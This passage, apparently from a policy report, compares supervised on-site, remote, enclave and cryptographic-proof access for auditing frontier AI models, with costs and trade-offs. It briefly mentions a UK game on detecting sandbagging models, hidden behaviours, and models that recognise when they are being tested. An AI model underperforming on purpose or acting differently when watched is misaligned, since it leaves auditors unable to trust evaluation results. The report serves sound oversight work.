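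Both Sable and FlashProve replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, because rounding on real chips varies slightly from run to run. This changes the model, so Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same most likely token as the original at only 86.3 per cent of positions. A developer would have to serve the whole-number version to the public for the proofs to apply to the model people use.

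If a developer did serve a model with proofs, the proofs would be better than on-site access for checking that the live service was still running the committed model. Auditors could check each answer long after they had left the site. The proofs would not show whether the model was safe, and the developer would still see every prompt.

### The four kinds of access compared

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor must trust | What the developer must trust | Use on a frontier model |
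|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised room | Any agreed work, including fine-tuning, with changes of plan along the way | That the developer loads the right model and does not read the tests | That auditors will not leak what they see and remember | Yes for records and monitoring systems; no detailed public account of a weight review |
| Remote interface | Queries, plus whatever internal signals the developer offers | The same, and that the interface reports signals correctly | The auditor's security, and that the signals do not reveal the weights | Routine for queries; rare for internal signals |
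| Secure enclave | Run code that both sides have approved | The chip maker, whoever runs the machine, and any code they cannot inspect | The chip maker, whoever runs the machine, and the limits on results | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, answers only |
| Cryptographic proof | Check that the committed model gave an answer | The mathematics and the checking software | That the proof hides the weights | Open models only, in the published results |

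The last column may miss private arrangements. Trask and colleagues write, without naming any evaluators, that many receive direct access to weights for certain high-stakes tests, and that these are mostly people with close ties to the developer, such as its own employees. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds a gap between the secure audit systems that are possible and those that developers have put in place.

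### Which questions justify a room

Open-ended study is the best reason to pay for on-site access, because auditors cannot plan it all in advance. An auditor who finds an odd pattern in the activations may want to write a new program that afternoon, ask an engineer what changed in training, and try again the next day. In an enclave, both sides must approve each new program, and a remote interface returns only the signals its designers expected auditors to want.

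A developer could fairly object that such studies have a poor record. In the UK sandbagging game, auditors with the weights and 240 person-hours correctly classified two of five models. In the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, the best tool for finding hidden behaviour did not use model internals. Risking the weights and spending $324,000 on such a study would be hard to justify for a routine release with no warning signs. It is much easier to justify when cheaper tests have found something that nobody can explain, or when the model is far more capable than any before it.

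Fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards should also be done on site, because the altered copy is more dangerous than the original. McCann-Sayles and Verma's list of methods for Pour Demain's design includes reading and steering activations but not fine-tuning. However, a remote service can already train a copy on an auditor's examples without giving anyone access to the weight files, and the most successful test in the UK game needed only one worked answer. These are good reasons to do ordinary fine-tuning remotely, but they are weaker when auditors want to choose their own training method, or when the copy will help with weapons or hacking and anyone with a stolen login could use it.

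After an incident, investigators need records, staff who can explain them and quick answers to new questions, all of which are easier to get on site. Charnock and colleagues add that auditors who already work there can start sooner because they know the systems and have signed the contracts. But the inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in managed without the weights or even queries to the main model, so it makes a stronger case for giving investigators a desk and a company laptop than for giving them access to the weights. They would need the weights, or at least a fine-tuned copy, only if the records didn't show whether the model would do it again.

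Fixed tests do not justify on-site access. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) recommends automated evaluations for their scale and their consistency across models. Automated grading of 10,000 answers works no better with the grading program's author on site. Public tests can run through an ordinary remote connection, and secret tests can run in an enclave.

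The saving grows with each release. Suppose an enclave test needs the same $70,000 of preparation as a visit, $10,000 of staff time for each repeat, and one day on sixteen accelerators every time. Testing six releases would cost about $128,000. Adding one full on-site review a year would bring the total to $452,000, compared with $1.7 million for six full reviews, though auditors could answer fewer questions with the enclave tests.

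Fixed tests can only find what their designers thought of, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A developer could also use good scores as a reason never to allow on-site access. A contract can guard against this by naming the results that trigger an on-site visit, such as a sudden drop in a model's score on dangerous tasks that its general ability does not explain.
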